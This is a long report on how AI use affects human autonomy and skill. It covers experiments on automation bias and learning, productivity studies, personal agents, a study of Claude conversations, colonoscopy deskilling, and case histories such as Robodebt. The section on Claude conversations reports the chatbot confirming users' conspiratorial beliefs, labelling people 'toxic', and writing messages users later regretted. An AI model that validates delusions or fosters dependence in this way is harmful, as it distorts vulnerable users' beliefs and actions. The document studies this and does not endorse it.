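A person who delegates a decision can keep control by checking the result. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, would make this check unreliable. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this bias with 2,784 people in the United States. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly found in the table, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

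The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the people had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the rest only had to mark it as wrong. The AI's first three figures were all correct for half of the people and all wrong for the others. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

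The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) cites this experiment as evidence that people correct AI less often when correction takes extra effort. The experiment did find this, but the effect was weak and did not reduce overall accuracy. People who had to supply the right figure missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for people's characteristics and the time they took. The bonus made no difference to accuracy, and three wrong answers at the start did not make people more suspicious later.

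People who liked AI missed more errors than people who were sceptical of it. Attitude towards AI was the strongest predictor of performance, but Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them better at the task. Fewer than half of the participants had completed the survey about their attitudes. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes were due to AI.

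Whether people caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on anything the researchers varied. People caught 82 per cent of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31 per cent of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Someone who looks over an AI system's work is therefore likely to find obvious slips and miss errors that take knowledge to detect. If people lose that knowledge, their right to overrule the system will be less useful.

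Experts who check work in their own field seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Someone who lets an AI assistant pick their insurance policy resembles neither group, because they have a lot at stake but little expertise. The experiments don't show whether stakes or expertise matters more.

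### Answers and hints

Experiments on learning have produced the clearest evidence that AI can cause losses and that those losses are avoidable. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey during mathematics practice. Some students had a GPT-4 chatbot that answered whatever they asked, others had a version with safeguards that gave hints but not the answer, and a third group had no AI.

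Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower than them on a later test taken without it. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but their test scores were about the same as those of students without AI, so their practice results greatly overstated what they had learned.

According to PsyPost, most students with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for answers, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Copying wrong methods may help explain why they did badly, and the better models of 2026 would have solved that problem. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adult programmers in a separate trial learned less even though their AI system could produce fully correct solutions.

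In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15 percentage points), a fairly large effect (d = 0.74). They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, supported the research, and the result went against its commercial interest.

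The AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding and fixing errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. They watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
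| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who used the assistant to understand the work scored roughly as well as those without AI, or better. But they chose how to use it, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. Curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 per cent comes from two people. The Turkish trial is better evidence on this point because it assigned hints to students at random.

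The two trials together support a simple explanation of why design matters. People learn by attempting a problem, getting stuck and finding out why, and they still do most of that work when they get a hint instead of the answer. Park and colleagues make the same assumption in their model of skill and delegation. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a small study in which learners gained more from a system designed for teaching than from an ordinary assistant (d = 0.56), though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.10 to 1.05.

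The Turkish trial is evidence that hints can prevent most of the loss, but a school that replaced its chatbots with tutors might not get the same result. In a lesson, a teacher can make sure pupils attempt the work, but a student working alone can ask another chatbot for the answer. Testing this would require a trial that gave every class the same tutor and varied only the supervision.

The students and programmers in these trials failed to acquire a new skill, rather than losing one they already had. A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies suggests that such loss can also happen. Failing to learn a skill may affect freedom in much the same way as losing one, because the person depends on the system either way, although a beginner will have no memory of managing without it.

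### Knowing whether AI helps

People need to know what they gain from delegating to AI to decide whether to keep doing it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that even experts can misjudge this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

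The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20 per cent. In fact, it had made the work 19 per cent longer. They got the direction wrong even though each had done about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without. Perhaps work that takes less effort feels shorter. The programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial also found the task easier, although they were not reliably faster.

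AI probably no longer slows programmers down. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI systems and 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both results are uncertain enough to be compatible with a small slowdown, but METR believes the real gain was larger. Its reasons are that many programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and that between 30 and 50 per cent of participants left out some tasks they didn't want to do without it.

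One programmer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison is similar to Illich's argument about cars, but the programmers could still work by hand, and if AI now makes them much faster, it is sensible to prefer it.

People can misjudge how much they benefit from faster tools. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but they said it raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

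METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier experiment and corrected their estimates, though they may instead do different work or have corrected too far. If METR's explanation is right, people can learn to allow for this error, whereas warnings failed to protect the writers.

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with AI rated their own learning lower than those without it did, and they also scored lower on the quiz. Using AI therefore does not always leave people unaware of its effects on them. The evidence that it does is strongest when people have nothing to compare with, as when an assistant suggests an opinion and they never see what they would have written alone.

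### Small steps and permanent change

Experiments support the claim that people don't notice how AI changes their opinions and, in one early trial, that they misjudge how much it helps them. They also support the claim that AI narrows people's freedom, but only in a limited sense: people who were given answers could later do less by themselves than people who had worked without AI. Nobody in these trials lost an alternative such as a bank branch or a staffed counter.

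None of the experiments tested the effect of introducing an assistant gradually. Participants received a complete assistant on the first day, whereas the argument about lost freedom concerns many small additions that people would have refused if offered all at once. A researcher could test this by giving one group an assistant that handles all their letters, bills and appointments from the start, and giving another group the same functions one at a time, a month apart. If the second group ended up delegating more and was less able to say what it had given up, the gradual introduction would have made a difference.

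Permanence is harder to test. The experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few months, and participants could walk away at the end. The Turkish students still had teachers and textbooks, and nobody has ruled out that a few weeks of ordinary lessons would have made up the loss. Researchers could add such lessons to a trial and measure how quickly people recover. They could not easily test what happens when a whole town stops using a service and its provider closes it, because that depends on what everyone does together. They would have to assign whole towns at random and follow them for years.

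Even short trials are becoming harder to run because they need people who will work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, 25 per cent still did after explicit warnings. The researchers solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens.

METR has since compared two AI systems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This design measures progress in AI well, and nobody has to give up their AI tools. But it has no group working without AI, so it cannot detect any loss in what people can do by themselves.

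## What data from AI systems in use show

Records of everyday AI use show what people choose to delegate, and can reveal habits that nobody would set up in an experiment, where researchers choose the tasks and usually stop observing within hours. Since September 2026, these habits have begun to include the use of personal agents, AI assistants that act through a user's own accounts.

### Assistants that act for their users

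OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December 2026 it opened them to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. It can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Meta's rival product, Muse, can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command. A second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online that the user hasn't approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*).

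By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) attributes this figure to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Fewer people use Muse regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and more than 3 million of them gave it at least one instruction. The rest may have been reading the suggestions Muse makes without being asked. Earlier in the year, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Muse's weekly users were less than 1 per cent of that number.

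These figures count people who have given an agent access, but they are a poor measure of how much those people delegate to it. Someone who lets Muse read their calendar counts the same as someone who lets it answer all their letters.

Agents can give people options they would not otherwise have had. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent called a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Few people would have rechecked the price. In another example, a dot watches several websites for flats that match the user's budget and preferences. The user still chooses the flat, but the dot has agenda control because it draws up the list. Approving each action protects the user from an unwanted purchase, but they could still miss a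 good flat that the dot left out.

Both products are too new for anyone to know what their users will be able to do without them after several years of use. There is much more evidence about ordinary chatbots.

### A test for conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could leave people "situationally disempowered". The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

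Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might instead pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, though she had always put nature first. Or she might ask the chatbot to write her comment to the planners because she is short of time, and the comment might not express what she thinks.

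The test is mainly about autonomy, and authenticity in particular. It doesn't measure how many options people have, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values would pass. It doesn't count lost skills either, unless people need those skills to see the world accurately, judge it for themselves or act on their values. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. Someone could therefore pass the test in every conversation while becoming steadily less able to manage without the chatbot.

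A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness, which creates the potential for disempowerment, but no harm follows if the doctor acts as the patient would want. They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The two upper levels look roughly like this:

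| What the conversation may distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI supports a doubtful belief or leaves a misunderstanding uncorrected | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different parts of life |

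To protect privacy, the researchers had two Claude models read the conversations. One discarded those irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and the other rated the rest. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of those given by people, but this is a lenient standard because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The first model also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe. The researchers acknowledge that the results are therefore approximate.

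### How common the problem is

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Fewer had severe potential to distort value judgements or actions, though each kind occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use, the rate was below 1 per cent. The 8 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 0.076 per cent, which covers only severe cases of one kind across all subjects.

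Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The data don't show how many people this would affect, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to the next. If the severe cases were spread evenly and at random, someone who has three conversations a day would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one within a year. If most of them involved a small group of people in crisis, that group would have them repeatedly and nearly everyone else would have none.

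Users in the flagged conversations mostly asked for Claude's opinions, whereas people in the experiments with biased writing assistants absorbed opinions they had not asked for. Some users suspected that relatives or intelligence services were spying on them, and Claude responded to everyday events with words like "CONFIRMED". It seldom invented false information and far more often agreed with what the user already believed. In most of these conversations, the beliefs grew more elaborate. Other users wanted a verdict on a partner or on their own behaviour, and Claude called people they knew "toxic" or "narcissistic" without helping the users work out what they themselves thought acceptable. Others had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and it added instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users in all three groups rarely argued with Claude.

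Some users had come to depend on Claude in daily life. The most reliant asked it whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had no working support from family, friends or professionals. A chatbot may be the only help these people can get at two in the morning, so it is hard to call their reliance a loss of freedom without knowing what help they would have had otherwise.

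### Potential and actual harm

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found evidence that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent (about 270). They found no such evidence for value judgements.

The people in the first group had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had supported. Most still held the beliefs. Many in the second group had sent messages written by Claude to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to, and regretted it, often at once. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (The summaries that the models produced give illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.)

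The difference is probably because someone who sends a bad message soon gets an angry reply or none, while someone who believes in a conspiracy can interpret almost anything as further proof. This suggests that people are less likely to notice AI's influence on their beliefs than on their actions. But the evidence comes from a very small share of users, many of whom were already in difficulty before they used the chatbot.

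Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since a person who regrets a message has no particular reason to return to tell Claude. Some cases may also have been wrongly counted as harm, because a model that reads only one side of a story can't determine whether a user who says her former husband is following her is mistaken.

Results might differ for other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different people. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in low figures. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so one might expect them to look harder for a problem. The researchers have published the instructions they gave the models, so other companies could run the same test on their own conversations.

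### An unexplained rise

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend instead in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and declined towards the end of the period.

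People who rate conversations are not typical users, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 400 complaints about faulty code and 50 conversations with potential for disempowerment. If a better model halves the number of complaints, 800 rated conversations remain. The share with potential for disempowerment then rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent, although the number is still 50.

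Sharma and colleagues discuss this explanation and several others. People might have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people might have started sending ratings. Users did talk more about personal subjects over the year, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change of subject can't fully explain the increase. The rates rose at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. As with the WildChat data, the timing alone doesn't show that new models caused the increase, which took several months, whereas a new model is released on a single day.

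Even a real rise in the rate would be weak evidence of a gradual loss of freedom, because the rate could also rise if different people started using the systems and no individual changed.

### Whether users would object

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this was true for all three kinds of disempowerment. The finding gives some reason to doubt that people would object to losing autonomy if they noticed it.

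The ratings for actual harm fit that view better. Users who had taken on false beliefs rated their conversations above average, while those who showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values rated theirs well below average. So people objected to the harm when they noticed it, and were pleased with the conversation when they didn't. But the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers often identified the second kind of harm from users' expressions of regret, and users who express regret are bound to give worse ratings.

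Unawareness is a doubtful explanation for the high ratings in the much larger group with potential for harm but no sign of it. Someone who types "tell me what to do" knows they are handing over a decision. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others on some matters. If so, at least some of the high ratings come from people who understood the arrangement and liked it. Whether their preference is inverted, in Margondai and colleagues' sense, depends on whether they could still write the message or make the decision themselves, which a thumbs up doesn't show.

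Another weakness of the ratings is that users rate a whole conversation, usually soon after it ends, without seeing what Claude might have written instead. A woman who gets a firm verdict on her husband may be grateful that evening and think differently a month later. Researchers could ask users to rate the same conversation again after a month, or randomly give some of them an answer that helps them think through the decision instead of a verdict. If people still preferred the verdict after living with its consequences, it would be much harder to argue that they would object if they noticed.

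High ratings matter because developers commonly train chatbots using a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. To test one, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of them 32 times. Always choosing the answer that the preference model scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. This is mildly reassuring, since the ratings alone suggested that training would make the problem worse, but it also means that ordinary training of this kind would not have corrected it.

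### Doctors working without their AI system

The Claude data don't cover loss of skill, the subject of the best-known study of AI in a hospital setting. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for colonoscopies in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

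Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, 795 from the three months before an AI system was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

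Some accounts describe this as a fall of 6 percentage points and others as a fall of 21 per cent, and both are correct. Out of every 1,000 patients, the doctors found adenomas in 284 before and 224 afterwards, a drop of 60, which is 21 per cent of 284. Detection rates also depend on how many patients have adenomas, so the 21 per cent fall does not show that the doctors lost a fifth of their skill. Because of chance variation, the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

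A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the fall, because other things changed as well. If patients in the second period were healthier in ways that age and sex don't capture, the doctors would have found less even if they were just as good at looking. The second period also included a winter of the COVID-19 pandemic. The doctors were busier, too. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness might explain some of the difference.

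A comparison group of similar doctors who never received the system would have helped show how much of the decline was due to AI. If their detection rate had fallen by 4 points over the same months, for example, AI would probably account for only about 2 of the 6 points in the other group. It would be even better to assign the system to some centres at random and test all the doctors on the same recorded examinations before and afterwards, since recordings don't vary with the season.

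Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, it could be a habit of attention more than a loss of ability. Doctors who are used to a system that marks growths may search the screen less actively when it is off, and might recover within weeks. Budzyń and colleagues did not test this, so their study is not evidence that the loss is permanent. The forgetting rate that Park and colleagues use for colonoscopy matches a 21 per cent fall over twelve weeks, so it is as uncertain as that fall.

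The study is more useful for showing how a loss can escape notice. The 19 doctors each did about 34 examinations without AI in the second period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new one. Chance alone often changes such a count by two or three, so no doctor could have detected the change from experience, and it was visible only in the combined records of all 19.

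### Software that manages workers

Claude's users chose to start each conversation, but many people also deal with software at work that someone else chose. Economists call it algorithmic management when software does some or all of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, monitoring workers and rating the results.

The OECD paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90 per cent of firms in the United States used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. These tools include programs that draw up weekly rotas and programs that rank warehouse workers by speed, and they need not involve AI. The figures therefore show that the practice is common, but not how tightly it controls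 workers.

Most of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about whether the tools could be trusted. More than a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable when a tool got something wrong, and a similar share said they could not easily follow how it produced its results or that it did too little to protect workers' health.

The second of these worries bears most directly on freedom. For example, a courier's app may assign her deliveries, time her breaks and lower her rating when she is late. If she complains that the rating is unfair, her manager may be unable to tell whether she is right. Neither she nor the manager who nominally holds this power over her can then effectively challenge it. She agreed to this only in the sense that she took the job. She could resign, but if nearly all large employers in her area use similar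 software, resigning would not free her from it.

Human supervisors have always assigned and judged work, sometimes spitefully. Software that applies a published rule to everyone could leave the courier less exposed to a supervisor's moods. She would be freer by Philip Pettit's standard if she could see the rule and appeal the result. The OECD survey can't show how often this happens, because only managers answered it.

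### Chosen and imposed losses

The courier and the man who lets Claude write his messages to his girlfriend may both lose some control over their lives, but for different reasons. The man can stop at any time, and if he doesn't, it is because he hasn't noticed a loss or thinks the benefit is worth it. Noticing the loss doesn't help the courier, who is reminded of it every day when the app cuts her lunch short.

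The assumption that people would resist if they could see what was happening therefore fits the man better than the courier. She already knows the system may be unfair, so a warning on the screen would give her no new information. Her resistance would depend on whether she can contest a decision, whether her colleagues would join her, and whether the firm still employs anyone who could do the rota by hand.

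The doctors in Poland were somewhere in between, since they worked in centres that had adopted the system, and their patients had even less say in it. Personal agents could move in the same direction. OpenAI offers Dots to individuals who choose to pay for them, but it switches them on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, so an employee there may get one without choosing to. If her colleagues' dots then begin to answer every message within a minute, she will have a reason to use hers whether or not she likes it.

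## Case histories: options that were lost, noticed and sometimes restored

An employee who objects to a system her employer has imposed may understand the problem perfectly and still be unable to change anything. Four case histories suggest how that happens. Only one, British police use of live facial recognition, involves AI. The other three are analogies: an Australian welfare scheme based on simple arithmetic, the decline of cash in Sweden and Switzerland, and the US Navy's decision to stop teaching officers to navigate by the stars.

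### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions can follow fixed rules without any AI. Robodebt's main rule was to divide a person's annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight.

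Recipients had to report what they earned each fortnight, because the law based their benefits on fortnightly income. The tax office had a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme divided the year's income by the number of fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly. If they could not, it demanded money back.

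Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at $500 a fortnight, and count $6,500 as unreported income for the 13 fortnights she was on benefits.

People kept their legal right to benefits, but they could no longer count on keeping the payments. The department could demand the money back unless they found payslips from as long ago as 2010. Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually when the recipient agreed and other evidence supported the figure. In 2016 Parliament also removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts and let the department stop some debtors from leaving the country. A minister approved using this power for Robodebt in 2018, so a person could have been stopped from leaving the country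 over a debt that did not exist.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) recounts that in 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averages might be unlawful. The same year, the Department of Human Services, which designed the scheme, found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those its staff calculated by hand. Its officials responded to the legal objection by removing the references to averaging from the proposal.

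People outside the legal teams soon raised concerns too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the process missed information she needed to calculate a debt. Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament, recalls in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023) that he heard from many distressed constituents that year and took their complaints to ministers and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled in one recipient's case that averaging was unlawful because it provided too little evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes.

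By then the Ombudsman was investigating. Officials withheld the 2014 legal advice from his office, then handed it over, falsely claiming that they had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system met legal requirements, and ministers and officials cited his report for years.

Two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. The government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging, but the first case led it to seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaging was unlawful. In November, almost four years after Taylor's first warning and about five years after the lawyers' earlier advice, the government stopped raising debts on the basis of averages alone.

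The government cancelled the debts and repaid the money. It had expected to save $4.8 billion but lost about $565 million, not counting a further settlement that the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts that settlement at $475 million, and SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share it, an average of $3,800 each. Money could not undo all the harm. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

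Holding officials to account took even longer. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because their key admissions to it were not admissible in criminal court.

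The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended considering a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review and a body to audit the systems. The Attorney-General's Department has consulted the public on such a framework. Australia has undone the scheme, but The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported in September 2026 that the government had still not committed to introducing these safeguards, and an independent member of parliament had introduced her own bill.

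The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that an ombudsman with all the facts might not have been enough. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and it used self-learning software to help choose whom to check. In August 2017, the Dutch ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families and called for compensation. The government did not resign over the affair until January 2021.

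### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition films everyone who walks past a camera and uses AI software to compare each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the software finds a likely match, an officer decides whether to stop the person. Neighbourhood Watch's *Government launches consultation facial recognition technology* lists two other types that British police use, neither of which checks a whole crowd: retrospective, which searches existing images, and operator-initiated, in which an officer chooses to check one person's face.

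Where the cameras are running, people can no longer walk down the street without the police checking their faces against a list. The loss each time is tiny, because the system deletes the face data of people who don't match, and no one speaks to most of them. But someone who expects cameras at every demonstration may hesitate to attend, even if no officer ever stops her.

South Wales Police began using facial recognition in 2017 and may have scanned about 500,000 faces in the first two years. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, counted more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. The Home Office (2025), in a consultation paper, reports 962 arrests over the same period, for offences including rape. That is about one arrest for every 3,000 faces scanned.

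Avoiding the cameras can attract attention. During a trial of the cameras in Romford, east London, in 2019, a man covered his face as he walked past. Police stopped and photographed him, and after an argument they fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, noticed a police van with facial recognition cameras while shopping in December 2017, and saw the cameras again at a protest three months later. He took South Wales Police to court with support from the civil rights group Liberty. The High Court ruled against him in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had acted unlawfully. The rules had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not adequately assessed the effects on privacy or done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

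The judges did not ban the technology and considered the intrusion on Bridges himself proportionate. Police forces rewrote their policies and kept using it. They rely on their general powers to prevent crime, within data protection, equality and human rights laws that Parliament did not write with facial recognition in mind. *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, complains that the technology has spread among police forces and private companies without specific legislation, and that the government was planning more deployments while still consulting on the rules.

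That consultation ran from December 2025 to 12 February 2026, and the Home Office promised a response within 12 weeks. It was a step towards a law, more than eight years after police first used live facial recognition in South Wales. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* calls such a law long overdue. It asks Parliament to list the purposes that could justify the most intrusive uses and to require independent authorisation for them. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026), William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics, calls the reform a once-in-a-generation opportunity.

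Even a strict law like this could leave a large gap. Page objects in *Two cameras, two rules* (2026) that the proposal covers only law enforcement, although shops also use live facial recognition in public places. A shopper who wants to avoid a face scan has much the same problem whether the police or a shop owns the camera.

Many people want the police to catch violent offenders, and a woman who feels safer walking home may gain more freedom from the cameras than she loses, so the delay doesn't prove that people oppose them. The better complaint is that police made the technology routine before Parliament voted on any rules for it. By the time legislators decide, a strict limit will mean taking away something that officers already rely on.

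### Cash in Sweden and Switzerland

Cash use in Sweden fell without a ban. Customers paid by card or phone because it was quicker, and shops and banks adjusted. In surveys by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, the share of people who had used cash for their latest purchase fell from 39 per cent in 2010 to 9 per cent in 2020.

The decline in cash use reinforced itself. Suppose a shop spends 20,000 kronor a year on counting, insuring and transporting cash, however little it takes. With 10,000 cash payments a year, each costs the shop 2 kronor. With 1,000, each costs 20 kronor, which may be more than the profit on a sandwich. The shop puts up a sign refusing cash, as Swedish law generally allows. Banks then have less reason to keep counters that handle cash, so the remaining shops find it harder to deposit their takings. Customers find cash less useful and carry less of it. Each party acts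 sensibly, but the result is close to what Illich called a radical monopoly.

Older people objected early, and in 2016 a pensioners' organisation gave the government a petition with about 139,000 signatures. Since January 2021 the law has required the largest banks to let people withdraw cash and businesses deposit it. This restored only part of the option, because a chemist can still refuse the cash a pensioner has withdrawn. The Riksbank has since argued for a duty to accept cash for essential goods such as food and medicine, partly because a war or a cyberattack could stop electronic payments. This national security argument may succeed even though the pensioners' complaints of inconvenience did not.

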